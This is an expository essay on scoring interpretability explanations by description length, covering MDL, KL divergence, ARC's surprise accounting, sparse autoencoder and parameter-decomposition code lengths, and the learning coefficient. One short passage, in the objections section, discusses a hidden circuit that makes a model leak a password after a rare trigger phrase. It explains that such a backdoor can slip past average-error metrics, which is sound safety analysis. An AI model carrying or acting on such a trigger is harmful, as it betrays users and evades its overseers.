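A receiver can split a stream of bits into messages if no codeword is the beginning of another. The codewords 0, 10 and 11 meet this condition, and $2^{-1}+2^{-2}+2^{-2}=1$. For any such code, the sum of $2^{-\text{length}}$ is at most 1, so short codewords are in limited supply, just as high probabilities are. Every code therefore corresponds to a probability distribution. Conversely, for every distribution $q$ there is a code that spends $-\log_2 q(y)$ bits on outcome $y$. (Codewords have whole-number lengths, but encoding a long sequence as one message keeps the rounding below one bit in total.)

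So an explanation that assigns probabilities to the model's outputs comes with a code for them. Suppose the receiver already has $N$ prompts, and the sender wants to transmit one output for each, sampled from the model. On a given prompt the model has output probabilities $p$ and the explanation has $q$. The expected cost of one output is

$$\sum_y p(y)\log_2\frac{1}{q(y)}=\sum_y p(y)\log_2\frac{1}{p(y)}+\sum_y p(y)\log_2\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}.$$

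The first term on the right is the entropy $H$ of the model's output, and the second is the KL divergence of the explanation from the model. Averaging both over prompts and adding the $L$ bits needed to state the explanation gives the expected length of the whole message:

$$L+N\,(H+D_{\mathrm{KL}}).$$

In the earlier example, where the model's probabilities were 0.9 and 0.1 and the circuit's were 0.6 and 0.4, each output takes on average 0.47 bits to encode with the model's probabilities and 0.80 bits with the circuit's. The difference of 0.33 bits is the KL divergence of 0.23 nats, converted to bits. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) derives the same formula for learning from data, with the true distribution of labels in place of the model's outputs.

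KL divergence is therefore the distortion measure that is in the same unit as explanation length. A squared error between logits would have to be converted into bits. Grünwald also shows that if the second part codes the data with anything but $-\log_2 q$, there are cases with just two hypotheses in which MDL picks the wrong one no matter how much data arrives.

### The exchange rate

The entropy term is the same for every explanation of a given model, so only $L+N D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ matters for comparisons. Suppose explanation A takes 500 bits and has a KL divergence of 0.10 bits per prediction, while B takes 2,000 bits and has a divergence of 0.02. For 10,000 predictions, the total is 500 + 1,000 = 1,500 bits for A and 2,000 + 200 = 2,200 for B. For 100,000 predictions, it is 10,500 for A and 4,000 for B. B is 1,500 bits longer but its divergence is 0.08 bits lower per prediction, so B has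 the lower total once $N$ exceeds 1,500 / 0.08 = 18,750. If the divergences were in nats, the threshold would drop to about 13,000.

$N$ is thus the exchange rate between the two axes of a size-loss curve, provided the size axis is in bits. Let $\delta(L)$ be the lowest divergence available at length $L$. If the curve is smooth, the total $L+N\delta(L)$ has its minimum where

$$1+N\,\delta'(L)=0,\qquad\text{or}\qquad \delta'(L)=-\frac{1}{N}.$$

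At this point, one more bit of explanation reduces divergence by $1/N$ bits per prediction, or one bit over all $N$ predictions. Rate-distortion theory gives the whole curve but no reason to prefer any point on it, while MDL selects a point but requires a value for $N$.

Some good explanations don't win at any $N$. Suppose the example also includes an explanation C, with 1,500 bits and a divergence of 0.06. It beats A only when $N$ is above 25,000, but B already beats it above 12,500. C is the best explanation within a limit of 1,500 bits, but minimizing a weighted sum can't select it because it lies above the straight line from A to B. The curve for a single network can bulge in this way, so varying $N$ may miss part of it.

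The search methods described earlier contain implicit exchange rates. ACDC deletes an edge when the divergence rises by less than $\tau$. If stating an edge takes $b$ bits, this is the right decision for $N=b/\tau$, so a threshold of 0.01 bits with 10 bits per edge implies an $N$ of 1,000. The per-node penalty $\kappa$ in Gao and colleagues' pruning objective works the same way, except that their error term is cross-entropy on the true labels.

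We can also use description length to choose between the earlier circuits, one with 400 edges and a loss of 0.15 and the other with 200 edges and a loss of 0.20. If the losses are KL divergences in nats per prediction and each edge takes 10 bits to describe, the larger circuit gives a shorter total description for more than about 28,000 predictions.

### What N should be

In ordinary statistics, $N$ is the number of observations, which the researcher can't choose. But someone explaining a trained network can sample as many outputs as they like, so the data don't determine $N$.

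One candidate for $N$ is the number of predictions the model will make while people use it. This at least describes a message someone could want to send, but the number is enormous for a popular model. In Koike-Akino's compression experiment, rounding and pruning the weights saved 131 million bytes at a divergence of 0.0089. If the divergence is in nats, the original file gives the shorter total only above roughly 80 billion predictions. A widely used chatbot probably generates that many tokens within days. At such an $N$, almost any gain in accuracy justifies almost any length, so the best "explanation" is close to a copy of the weights.

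Setting $N$ to the number of test prompts makes it more manageable, but then doubling the test set changes the preferred circuit even though the network is the same. The size of the model's training set has a similar problem, because it is relevant to the weights that training produced but not to how accurately someone needs to understand the trained network.

Even when the number of observations, $N$, is given, it may not be the right exchange rate. Grünwald and Langford showed in 2004 that the standard rule, which weights both parts of the message equally, can fail in the worst case to reach the best hypothesis even with unlimited data (recounted in Zhu and Srebro, 2025, *Quantifying Overfitting along the Regularization Path for Two-Part-Code MDL in Supervised Classification*). The rule seems to penalize length too little, which is the same as setting $N$ too high.

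In *Interpretability as Compression*, Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024) avoid this choice by fixing a tolerance for error and looking for the shortest description within it. They trained sparse autoencoders of different widths on images of handwritten digits, all with the same reconstruction error. The shortest description used features that resembled pen strokes. Sparser autoencoders had features close to whole digits, and denser ones had small fragments. The result is attractive, but someone still has to choose the tolerance. The size of the dataset also still affects the comparison, because the sender transmits the dictionary of features once and the active features for every input, so the dictionary's size matters less as the number of inputs grows.

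I don't think any of these choices follows from the theory. $N$ is better read as how much accuracy matters for some purpose. A researcher who doesn't want to choose $N$ can instead report the break-even value, which here is 18,750 predictions, with A better below it and B better above.

### Learning curves as code lengths

So far we have taken $L$ as known, but the same hypothesis can be long under one code and short under another, a weakness of MDL that Grünwald discusses at length. One rule is that the code for hypotheses must not change with the sample size. Otherwise we could give short codewords, for each sample size, to hypotheses that memorize a sample of that size, and we would overfit however much data we had. For many classes of hypotheses, any fixed code leads to the right choice with enough data, but with small samples the code can determine which hypothesis we choose.

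In 1984 Rissanen introduced a way to avoid designing a code for hypotheses by hand. In a prequential (predictive sequential) code, the sender and receiver agree on a learning algorithm instead. The sender encodes the first output using the untrained predictor's probabilities. Both sides then train the predictor on that output, use the updated predictor for the second output, and so on. The receiver can reproduce the current predictor at each step, so the sender doesn't need to transmit it.

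The learning algorithm needs to give every possible symbol a nonzero probability. Suppose the data are 0, 0, 1 and the predictor uses the frequencies seen so far. After two zeros it gives a 1 a probability of zero, so the third symbol would take infinitely many bits to encode. Laplace's rule avoids this by adding one imaginary 0 and one imaginary 1 to the counts. It gives the three symbols probabilities of 1/2, 2/3 and 1/4, for a total of about 3.6 bits.

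To get a length for the final predictor alone, Marty and colleagues subtract what the data would have cost with that predictor from the start:

$$L\approx\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl[\log_2 p_N(y_i\mid x_i)-\log_2 p_i(y_i\mid x_i)\bigr].$$

Here $p_i$ is the predictor trained on the first $i-1$ examples. The sum is the area between the learning curve and its final level. If the loss falls linearly from 1 bit to 0.2 bits over 1,000 examples and then stays there, the final predictor has a length of 400 bits. A predictor is simple under this definition if the algorithm learns it quickly.

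Marty's group used this to predict which features a network will rely on. Their images of digits carried three clues to whether the digit was below 5: its shape, its color, and a small watermark from a bank of random patterns. They estimated the length of a predictor for each clue by training a network on data with the other clues shuffled. They calculated the dataset size at which a longer but more accurate predictor would give a smaller total description length. The theory predicted that, as the data grew, networks would switch from color to shape in one setup and from shape to watermarks in another. Across many variants, the predicted switching points had a correlation of 0.976 with the observed ones. However, real networks shifted gradually, whereas the theory predicts that they drop one clue entirely for another.

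This is good evidence that the tradeoff between length and error describes something about training. To use it to score explanations, we could train a small network to imitate the model and measure both the network's description length and its KL divergence in bits, without counting edges. But the length would depend on the learning algorithm, and pretraining the network on related data would shorten it. The score would also reflect only the model's behavior, so two models that compute the same function by different mechanisms would score the same.

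### Surprise accounting

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, adds up bits in a similar way but keeps the mechanism in view. The question is how surprising a fact about a network remains once someone has explained it:

$$\text{total surprise}=\text{surprise of the explanation}+\text{surprise given the explanation}.$$

The first term counts the facts about the network that the explanation depends on, and the second measures how unlikely the behavior still is given those facts. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024) works through a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs. Each input feeds both a top half and a bottom half, and a final gate combines the two halves. The output is TRUE for all 256 combinations of input values.

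With no explanation, each of the 256 outputs is equally likely to be TRUE or FALSE, so the surprise is 256 bits. Stating that the final gate is an OR rather than an AND takes 1 bit. An OR gate with random inputs is TRUE three quarters of the time, which leaves $256\log_2(4/3)\approx106.25$ bits of surprise, for a total of 107.25. Describing a pattern in the NOT gates takes another 15 bits. The pattern implies that the two halves tend to disagree, which raises the chance of TRUE to 0.78125 and brings the total to 107.17. It takes 7 more bits to state that every AND in the top half matches an OR in the bottom half, and every OR matches an AND. Together, these facts imply that the bottom half is the exact negation of the top, so the output must be TRUE, no surprise remains, and the total is the 23 bits of explanation.

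| Explanation | Bits to state it | Bits left over | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| Final gate is OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Plus pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Plus pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The leftover surprise is exactly $N D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ with $N=256$, because the circuit gives TRUE a probability of 1 and the explanation gives it 0.75 or 0.78125. Whether a longer explanation reduces the total description length still depends on the number of inputs. Describing the NOT gates adds 15 bits, and it takes at least 255 inputs for them to remove that much surprise, so the 256 inputs here are barely enough. The full explanation gives a shorter total than the one-bit explanation from 54 inputs on.

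Under plain MDL, the best explanation would instead be "always TRUE", the shortest description of the 256 outputs. That description is accurate but doesn't explain why this circuit behaves that way. Surprise accounting requires an explanation that derives the behavior from the gates, but its totals depend on an arbitrary assumption about what a typical circuit looks like. Counting 1 bit for the OR gate, for example, assumes that AND and OR were equally likely.

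ARC also offers a test of whether an explanation is complete, which a size-loss curve does not provide. The test compares the total surprise with the bits of optimization used to produce the behavior. If the two match, there is no reason to expect a better explanation. This is easy to check for the gates, because the designer chose the top half at random and built the bottom half as its negation.

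In January 2026, ARC's *AlgZoo* applied the test to small trained networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. The smallest has 10 parameters, takes two numbers, and makes an error about once in 13,000 tries. Its two output scores differ by a simple linear function in each of several wedges of the input plane. Checking the signs and sizes of the weights takes 14 bits, and checking which coefficient is larger in four of the wedges takes 4. In two other wedges, the coefficients agree to within one part in $2^{11}$, which adds about 22 bits. The total is around 40 bits, with almost no surprise left over. ARC considers this a full understanding because training could plausibly have performed about 40 bits of optimization, but nobody has measured the actual amount.

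The method quickly becomes difficult as networks grow. ARC thinks it has more or less understood a network with 32 parameters, by exploiting approximate symmetries. The researchers also studied a network with 432 parameters that is right 95.3% of the time, and found neurons that track the largest number so far. They used this idea to build a larger network by hand that is right 99% of the time, but they couldn't turn it into an estimate of the trained network's accuracy, so there is no total to report. Much published interpretability work stops at about this stage. ARC now focuses instead on how close an estimate gets to the true accuracy for a given amount of computation.

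### Precision scales

The essay *Dmitry's Koan* takes a practical approach to the exchange rate. Its central claim is that a network can be interpreted only at some scale of precision. At one extreme, a table of which words tend to follow each sequence of two or three words explains most of the drop in loss between an untrained network and an 80-billion-parameter Llama model. At the other, a complete account would have to include every accident of training noise. Few people would accept either as an interpretation, but it is often unclear where between these extremes a paper's explanation is meant to fall.

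A circuit that memorizes a passage can improve predictions on test data too, if the passage also appears there. The essay's example is a passage of obscure fan fiction that a few dozen websites have copied. Measuring loss on new text therefore doesn't settle whether such a circuit belongs in the explanation. That depends on the exchange rate $N$. If the circuit takes 500 bits to state and saves 20 bits once in every million predictions, it belongs only if $N$ is above 25 million. Choosing $N$ sets how rare a behavior can be before the explanation leaves it out.

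The essay proposes a "natural scale" for a model: the gap in loss between it and a much stronger one. Patterns that affect the loss by less than this gap are small compared with the model's existing errors. The essay suggests deliberately degrading the model to see which patterns survive at a coarser scale. An algorithm combines gradient descent with random noise to sample weights that are near the trained ones but have a chosen, higher loss. This is meant to destroy circuits that carry a lot of information for little benefit, such as those that store memorized passages, and leave the general ones. Researchers would then repeat their experiment on the degraded model.

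This is a proposal rather than a result, and the essay raises doubts about whether loss is the best measure of precision. Fine-tuning and scaling up a model's largest logits both change the loss unpredictably. The natural scale also depends on which stronger model exists at the time, so an explanation that was precise enough one year could be too coarse the next, even if the model it explains hasn't changed.

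### Objections to a single total

Adding length and error loses information. At $N=18{,}750$, explanations A and B both total 2,375 bits, although one is four times as long and the other five times as inaccurate. Someone who wants to read the explanation would prefer the shorter one, and someone who wants to predict the model with it would prefer the more accurate one, but the total doesn't show which is which. ARC's *Competing with sampling* is an extreme example of how requirements depend on use. It allows an explanation to be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to a person, because an algorithm will use it.

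The total depends on average error, which is a more serious problem for safety. A circuit that makes the model leak a password after a rare trigger phrase could be as long as the fan fiction circuit and save as many bits on average, so any $N$ that excludes one excludes the other. Keeping only the password circuit requires a different distribution of prompts or a separate weight for harmful outputs, and neither comes from coding theory.

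The exchange rate also doesn't carry over from one model to another. The interpretability researcher Lucius Bushnaq argues that the same KL divergence probably corresponds to far more lost structure in GPT-4 than in GPT-2. Destroying 95% of GPT-2's circuits might change its predictions a great deal, but in GPT-4 the remaining 5% might still get most common tokens roughly right. An $N$ large enough to require a reasonably complete explanation of GPT-2 could therefore allow a very incomplete one of GPT-4, and there is no known formula for how much to raise it.

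## Counting the length of an explanation

The earlier comparison between circuits of 200 and 400 edges used an assumed description length of 10 bits per edge. The actual length depends on how many edges the network has, how many of them the circuit uses, and what the receiver already knows.

### From edges to bits

Suppose a network has $E$ edges and a circuit keeps $k$ of them. There are $\binom{E}{k}$ possible circuits of that size, so a code that treats them all alike needs $\log_2\binom{E}{k}$ bits to pick one out. If the receiver doesn't have the weights, each one adds another $b$ bits:

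$$L=\log_2\binom{E}{k}+k\,b .$$

The receiver also needs to know $k$, but that takes only about 20 bits when $E$ is a million. Gao and colleagues found that circuits in dense networks had roughly 16 times as many edges as those in sparse ones. The first two rows below show two circuits whose edge counts differ by that ratio, each from a network with a million edges, with 8 bits per weight.

| Edges kept | Bits to name them | Bits for their weights | Total |
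|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,468 | 800 | 2,268 |
| 1,600 | 17,160 | 12,800 | 29,960 |
| 500,000 | 999,990 | 4,000,000 | 4,999,990 |
| 1,000,000 | 0 | 8,000,000 | 8,000,000 |

In bits, the larger circuit is 13 times as long as the smaller one. Naming an edge takes about $\log_2(E/k)+1.44$ bits when $k$ is much smaller than $E$, so each edge takes fewer bits as the circuit grows and more as the network grows. If the 1,600 edges came from a network with a billion edges, each would take another 10 bits to name, and the larger circuit would be 20 times as long as the smaller one. So a circuit with 16 times as many edges can be more or less than 16 times as long in bits.

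The last row of the table shows why it matters whether the receiver has the model. *Quantum Kolmogorov Complexity* restates the classical definition, in which the length of an object $x$ given $y$ is the length of the shortest program that outputs $x$ when it receives $y$ as an extra input. For a circuit, $y$ is the full network, so only the column for naming edges counts. That column rises to about a million bits at half the edges and then falls to zero, so "run the network" is again a perfect explanation that takes almost no bits. A standalone explanation avoids this problem because it has to include the weights.

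A standalone explanation has to include more than a list of edges. In a network with a million nonzero weights, naming the nine edges of Gao and colleagues' quote circuit would take about 161 bits. Someone without the model would also need the nine weights, the scale and shift fitted to the output, and roughly one constant for each of the 12 remaining nodes to account for the influence of the frozen nodes. At 8 bits each, these 23 numbers add 184 bits.

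When nodes are pruned instead of edges, the sender only has to name the nodes, because a receiver with the model can look up every edge between them. In the earlier example, ten residual channels feed ten neurons through 100 edges in a dense network and 12 in a sparse one. If each network has 10,000 nodes, naming these 20 takes 205 bits, so the two circuits are equally long for a receiver with the model. A receiver without the weights needs another 800 bits for the dense circuit's 100 weights. For the sparse circuit, it takes 50 bits to state which 12 of the 100 pairs are connected and 96 bits to give their weights. The totals are 1,005 and 351 bits, a ratio of about 3, although the edge counts differ by a factor of 8.

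### Dictionaries of features

Sparse autoencoders have a similar code. If $L_0$ features out of a dictionary of $D$ are active on a token, and the strength of each takes $B$ bits, Ayonrinde and colleagues bound the description length per token by

$$DL\lesssim L_0\,(B+\log_2 D).$$

Their example is an autoencoder for one layer of GPT-2, with 25,000 features, of which 65 are active on a typical token. Each active feature takes 7 bits for its strength and about 14.6 bits to identify it among the 25,000, so the description takes $65\times(7+14.6)\approx1{,}405$ bits. Sending the layer's 768 activations directly, also at 7 bits each, takes 5,376 bits.

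Most of this saving comes from tolerating error. The autoencoder explains 93% of the variance, and Ayonrinde and colleagues acknowledge that comparing it with a lossless code is slightly unfair. The Gaussian formula from rate-distortion theory gives an upper bound of 1.92 bits per activation, or about 1,470 bits in total, for an ideal code that also loses 7% of the variance. The autoencoder's total can be reduced too, because the order in which the sender lists the active features carries no information. Using the subset code for the list reduces the total from 1,405 bits to about 1,100. With both changes, the autoencoder saves about a quarter of the bits, compared with about three quarters in the original figures.

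Ayonrinde and colleagues also consider the sparse extreme, in which every possible sequence of 128 tokens has its own feature. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so $D=50{,}257^{128}$ and $\log_2 D\approx1{,}999$. With one active feature, their formula gives $7+1{,}999=2{,}006$ bits. The paper gives 13,993 bits, which is $7\times1{,}999$, so the calculation appears to multiply two terms that the formula adds. The corrected figure is still above the autoencoder's 1,405 bits but well below the 5,376 for raw activations.

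Even 2,006 bits is an overestimate, because the dictionary only needs features for inputs that occur in the data. For a billion tokens, a feature's index takes 30 bits and its strength another 7. A lookup table therefore uses 37 bits per token, far fewer than any reasonable autoencoder, so the formula on its own favors memorizing the dataset.

A dictionary with one feature per input does not give a short description once the decoder is counted. A complete description includes the dictionary, because the receiver needs it to turn features back into activations. Ayonrinde and colleagues leave it out because the sender transmits it only once, which is reasonable for a dictionary of fixed size. Each feature has an output direction of 768 numbers, or 5,376 bits at 7 bits each, so 25,000 features take about 134 million bits. Over a billion tokens, that is 0.13 bits per token. But a dictionary with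 one feature per input adds 5,376 bits for every token, which makes the total slightly more than sending the activations directly. Comparisons between dictionaries of very different sizes should therefore count the decoder. Even the ordinary autoencoder has to encode about 34,000 tokens before its savings over raw 7-bit activations exceed the size of its dictionary.

### Splitting features

Minimizing description length can also favor different features than maximizing sparsity does. Wider autoencoders tend to split a feature into many narrow ones, such as dozens of features for the letter P in different contexts. Ayonrinde and colleagues study the simplest case, with two yes-or-no features, A and B. An autoencoder can represent A and B directly, or it can use three features that never occur together: A without B, B without A, and both. Splitting always reduces the average number of active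 features, because when A and B are both present, one feature is active instead of two.

If the sender encodes each feature separately, the average number of bits needed for a feature is the entropy of whether it is active. Suppose A and B are independent and each is present 10% of the time. Encoding them as two features takes 0.938 bits per input, while splitting them into three (A alone, B alone, and both together) takes 0.954, so splitting makes the description longer even though it is sparser. If A and B instead occur together 8% of the time, the three features take only 0.685 bits. Splitting therefore shortens the description only when the combination is common enough.

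Minimizing description length and maximizing sparsity also favor different codes when features are hierarchical. Suppose half of all images contain an animal, and half of those animals are birds. Separate features for "bird" and "other animal" take 1.62 bits per image. Sending "animal" first, and "bird" only when there is an animal, takes 1.5 bits. The hierarchical code is always at least as short, but it has more active features, so a method that only maximizes sparsity will never choose it.

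The formula also explains why pen strokes gave the shortest description of the handwritten digits. Ayonrinde and colleagues rounded the feature strengths as coarsely as they could without noticeably changing the error, which left about 5 bits per active feature. Most of the description went to the strengths of the many active features in narrow dictionaries, and to identifying which features were active in wide ones. The total was smallest at a width in between. This calculation also leaves out the decoder, which is large enough to matter here. The standard training set has 60,000 images of 784 pixels, so at 5 bits per number, the decoder would add about 65 bits per image for every thousand features. Including it would shift the minimum toward narrower dictionaries, though probably not all the way to the small fragments.

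### Components of the weights

Features describe activations, which are the results of a computation. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) instead applies description length to the weights that perform the computation. Its method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, looks for parameter components that sum to the network's weights, with only a few mattering on any one input. Each component can span several layers.

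The simplest component is a rank-one matrix, which reads a single direction in its input and writes a single direction in its output. Suppose there are $C$ such components, and stating how much one contributes on a given input takes $\alpha$ bits. Stating all the contributions then takes $C\alpha$ bits. Listing only the active components takes $\alpha+\log_2 C$ bits per active component, as it does for the features of an autoencoder.

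If two rank-one pieces are always active together, it is cheaper to give them one shared index. This takes $\log_2 C+2\alpha$ bits instead of $2\log_2 C+2\alpha$. Extending this to components of any rank gives the ideal objective,

$$L(x)=\sum_{c\ \text{active on}\ x}\Bigl(\log_2 C+\alpha\sum_l \operatorname{rank}(P_{c,l})\Bigr),$$

where $P_{c,l}$ is the part of component $c$ in layer $l$. In practice $\alpha$ sets the resolution of the decomposition. At $\alpha=0$ all the components merge and the result is the original network, while a very large $\alpha$ breaks everything into rank-one pieces. Since ranks and counts have no useful gradient, the method trains on smooth substitutes. Braun and colleagues recovered known mechanisms in three toy models this way, but the method was expensive and sensitive to its settings.

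In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) scaled the approach up to a four-layer, 67-million-parameter language model. They split its 24 weight matrices (excluding the embeddings) into rank-one subcomponents, about 10,000 of which ended up in use. A second network predicts which subcomponents are needed at each position in the text, an average of 205. Running the model with only those subcomponents raises its loss from 2.71 to 2.94.

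Naming 205 of the 9,972 subcomponents with the subset code takes about 1,440 bits. That is close to the figure for the GPT-2 autoencoder, but it covers the weight matrices of a whole, much smaller model, while the autoencoder covers the activations at one layer. A receiver who doesn't have the dictionary would need the subcomponents themselves. Each contains between 1,536 and 3,840 numbers, so at 8 bits per number, 205 of them take between 2.5 and 6.3 million bits. This makes the description for one position more than a thousand times longer than it would be for a receiver who has the dictionary.

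Lookup tables are a problem here too. Bushnaq and colleagues imagine a component for each input that reproduces the model's output on that input alone, plus one more component that makes them all sum to the real weights. Only one component is active at a time, so the description is very short, but the components have nothing to do with how the network works. The objective doesn't count the description length of the dictionary of components, so it can't exclude this solution. The method instead excludes it by requiring that removing supposedly unused components preserve the output, even when an adversary chooses which ones to remove.

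### The frequency penalty and clustering

A rank-one matrix can still contain two unrelated mechanisms. This happens, for example, when both write to the same direction but read from different ones, because their sum is then also rank one. Splitting the matrix doesn't reduce the number of active pieces, so Bushnaq and colleagues add a penalty that makes frequently used subcomponents disproportionately expensive. If a subcomponent is fully needed at $s$ positions in a batch and not at all elsewhere, its penalty is proportional to

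$$s\log_2(1+s).$$

One subcomponent used 1,000 times has a penalty of 9,967 in these units. Two used 500 times each have a combined penalty of 8,969, so splitting is better.

The logarithm can be justified in terms of precision. Storing a subcomponent with $b$ bits per number introduces a rounding error of about $2^{-b}$. This error adds to the KL divergence each time the subcomponent is used, so subcomponents used more often need more bits to keep the total below a fixed limit. If the divergence grows with the square of the error, each fourfold increase in use requires one more bit per number. Bushnaq and colleagues say they arrived at the form of the penalty largely by trial and error, so this derivation is more of a rationale than a proof.

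They then group subcomponents from different matrices into full components by minimizing

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k}s_i\,\bigl(\log_2 k+\alpha\, r_i\bigr),$$

where $k$ is the number of groups, $s_i$ is the number of positions at which any member of group $i$ is needed, and $r_i$ is the group's total rank. The first term is the cost of naming the group to someone who has the whole dictionary. The second is for someone who receives the explanation of a single position in isolation, and so needs the matrices themselves. Merging two groups saves an index whenever they occur together, but when only one is needed, the description includes the other for nothing.

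For two equally common rank-one pieces, merging pays if

$$\alpha<\frac{q}{1-q}\cdot\frac{\log_2 k}{2},$$

where $q$ is the probability that one is needed when the other is. With 10,000 groups, $\alpha=1$ merges pairs that coincide more than 13% of the time, and $\alpha=20$ requires 75%. If $\alpha$ were the literal number of bits in one of the smaller subcomponents, at 8 bits per number, it would be 12,288, and only pairs that coincide more than 99.9% of the time would merge. So although the objective has the form of a code length, $\alpha$ works as a preference about how fine the components should be. Bushnaq and colleagues didn't tune it carefully, because the subcomponents were already fairly interpretable without clustering.

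Bushnaq and colleagues also acknowledge that a short description of the weights in use is "merely a proxy measure" for a short description of the computation. The 205 active subcomponents at a position form 20,910 pairs, any of which might interact inside a nonlinear function, and a list of the active subcomponents doesn't describe those interactions. The proxy may be a good one if most pairs don't interact, and a preliminary analysis suggests that the interactions are simpler than the worst case. They say there is still no general measure of how simple a subcomponent's computation is.

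### How much the language matters

All of these lengths depend on a choice of language: edges, features, or components of the weights. Kolmogorov complexity has a partial answer to this. According to the invariance theorem, for any two universal programming languages $U$ and $V$ there is a constant $c$ such that

$$|K_U(x)-K_V(x)|\le c\qquad\text{for every } x.$$

The reason is that a program in one language can run in the other once we put an interpreter in front of it, and the interpreter's length doesn't depend on $x$. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) uses LISP and Python as an example and notes that the constant may be large.

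The theorem does not limit the size of the constant, and *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) shows how to exploit this. For any string, however complicated, we can define a new language that is identical to the old one except that a very short program outputs that string. The new language is still universal. In the same way, a researcher could add "the quote circuit" to the vocabulary and then describe that circuit in a few bits.

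*Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008) quotes Kolmogorov as supposing that estimates made in different reasonable languages would differ by hundreds of bits instead of tens of thousands. If he was right, changing the language would not close the gap of about 27,700 bits between the circuits with 100 and 1,600 edges. But the standalone quote circuit takes only about 345 bits, so a change of language could easily double its length or reduce it to almost nothing.

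In interpretability, the interpreter is often a learned dictionary of known size. A circuit drawn between autoencoder features may have very few edges, but nobody can read it without the dictionary, which took 134 million bits in the GPT-2 example. This is a reason to report the dictionary's length alongside the circuit's, and to choose the code before seeing which explanation it makes shorter. It isn't necessarily a reason to reject the circuit, because one dictionary can serve thousands of circuits.

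Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, try to include the reader's language in the total. They represent a model as a diagram of boxes joined by wires, where each box contains a function $f$. Their compositional description length is

$$L(\text{wiring})+\sum_f L(f)+L(\text{translation}).$$

The first two terms together give the length needed to represent the model. The third is the length needed to translate its parts into concepts the reader understands. The sum is an upper bound on the length of the explanation, since anyone who has the parts, the wiring and the translation can work out the explanation from them.

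The worked example is a linear classifier that takes 64 input features and identifies one of two animals and one of two colors. Each weight counts as 8 bits, and each box or wire as 16. As a single matrix, the classifier has 256 weights and a total of three boxes and wires, or 2,096 bits. Splitting it into an animal part and a color part that share some intermediate values reduces this to 208 weights but increases the boxes and wires to ten, for 1,824 bits. Cutting the unnecessary connection between the parts leaves 200 weights and nine boxes and wires, or 1,744 bits.

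Gauderis and colleagues say the particular constants matter less than the direction of the inequality, but the direction also depends on the constants. If each box or wire took more than about 75 bits, the single matrix would have the shortest description of the three. The separated version would still have a shorter description than the entangled one, however many bits each box or wire took, because it has fewer weights and fewer boxes and wires.

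A shorter representation also doesn't guarantee a shorter total, because the new parts may be harder to translate. Gauderis and colleagues show that compression always helps if the code for representations gives shorter codewords to whatever is easier to interpret. Choosing such a code requires knowing in advance what people find easy, and Gauderis and colleagues describe this part of the total as subjective. The framework therefore shows where the reader's language affects the total but doesn't quantify the effect.

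### The local learning coefficient

So far the number of bits per weight has been 5, 7 or 8, more or less by convention. The precision a network needs depends on how sensitive its loss is to each weight. Singular learning theory, a branch of statistics founded by Sumio Watanabe, deals with models, such as neural networks, in which many settings of the weights compute the same function. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman et al., 2023) uses it to measure how many bits a trained network's weights require.

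Take the trained weights $w^*$ and a small ball around them. Let $V(\epsilon)$ be the volume of the weight settings in the ball whose loss is within $\epsilon$ of the loss at $w^*$. If they fill an eighth of the ball, it takes 3 bits to specify that region, and in general it takes $-\log_2$ of the fraction they fill. Leaving aside a logarithmic factor, the volume shrinks as a power of the tolerance:

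$$V(\epsilon)\approx c\,\epsilon^{\lambda}.$$

The exponent $\lambda$ is the local learning coefficient. Halving a small tolerance divides the volume by $2^\lambda$, so specifying the weights takes $\lambda$ more bits.

With two weights and a loss of $w_1^2+w_2^2$, the good settings form a disc of area $\pi\epsilon$, so $\lambda=1$. More generally, a bowl-shaped minimum in $d$ dimensions has $\lambda=d/2$, so each halving of the tolerance takes half a bit per weight. With a loss of $w_1^2w_2^4$, either weight can vary freely if the other is zero. Here $\lambda=\tfrac14$, so reducing the tolerance sixteenfold takes only one extra bit.

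*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) gives exact values of $\lambda$ for a small network that represents six features in two dimensions. One solution arranges five of the features as a pentagon and has $\lambda=7$. Another arranges all six as a hexagon and has a lower loss but $\lambda=8.5$, because it constrains three more parameters and each adds one half to $\lambda$.

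The link to minimum description length comes from Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*. In their two-part code, the sender and receiver share an architecture, and a function has a short codeword if it occupies a large volume of weight space. For $n$ independent data points from a source that the architecture can represent exactly, the code exceeds the ideal length by

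$$\lambda\log n-(m-1)\log\log n+O(1),$$

where $m$ is a whole number that describes the shape of the minimum. The tolerance that gives this result is proportional to $1/n$, because $n$ data points can't justify finer distinctions. With a million data points, the leading term would be about 140 bits for a network with the pentagon's coefficient and 169 for one with the hexagon's. The theorem leaves the constant undetermined, and it could be larger than the difference between them.

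Lau and colleagues prove that $\lambda$ stays the same under any smooth, invertible change of variables near $w^*$. Doubling one matrix and halving the next, which changed the file size in Koike-Akino's experiments, therefore doesn't affect $\lambda$. But the constant $c$ and the total number of bits at a given tolerance still depend on how we parametrize the network. The coefficient $\lambda$ is the rate at which length grows as the tolerance shrinks, so two networks with the same $\lambda$ can need different numbers of bits at the same tolerance.

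For real networks, nobody can compute the volume directly. Lau and colleagues instead sample weights near $w^*$, using gradient descent with added noise, and measure how much the loss rises on average:

$$\hat\lambda=\frac{n}{\log n}\bigl(\mathbb E[L_n(w)]-L_n(w^*)\bigr).$$

Here $L_n$ is the average loss on $n$ examples. Urdshals and colleagues compared these estimates with ordinary compression in the Pythia language models, which have up to 6.9 billion parameters. They compressed each model until its loss rose by a fixed amount. Models with larger estimated coefficients were generally less compressible, and the relationship was close to linear over much of training when the models were compressed by rounding their weights. This is useful evidence that the estimate is related to length, because the true coefficients of large transformers are unknown.

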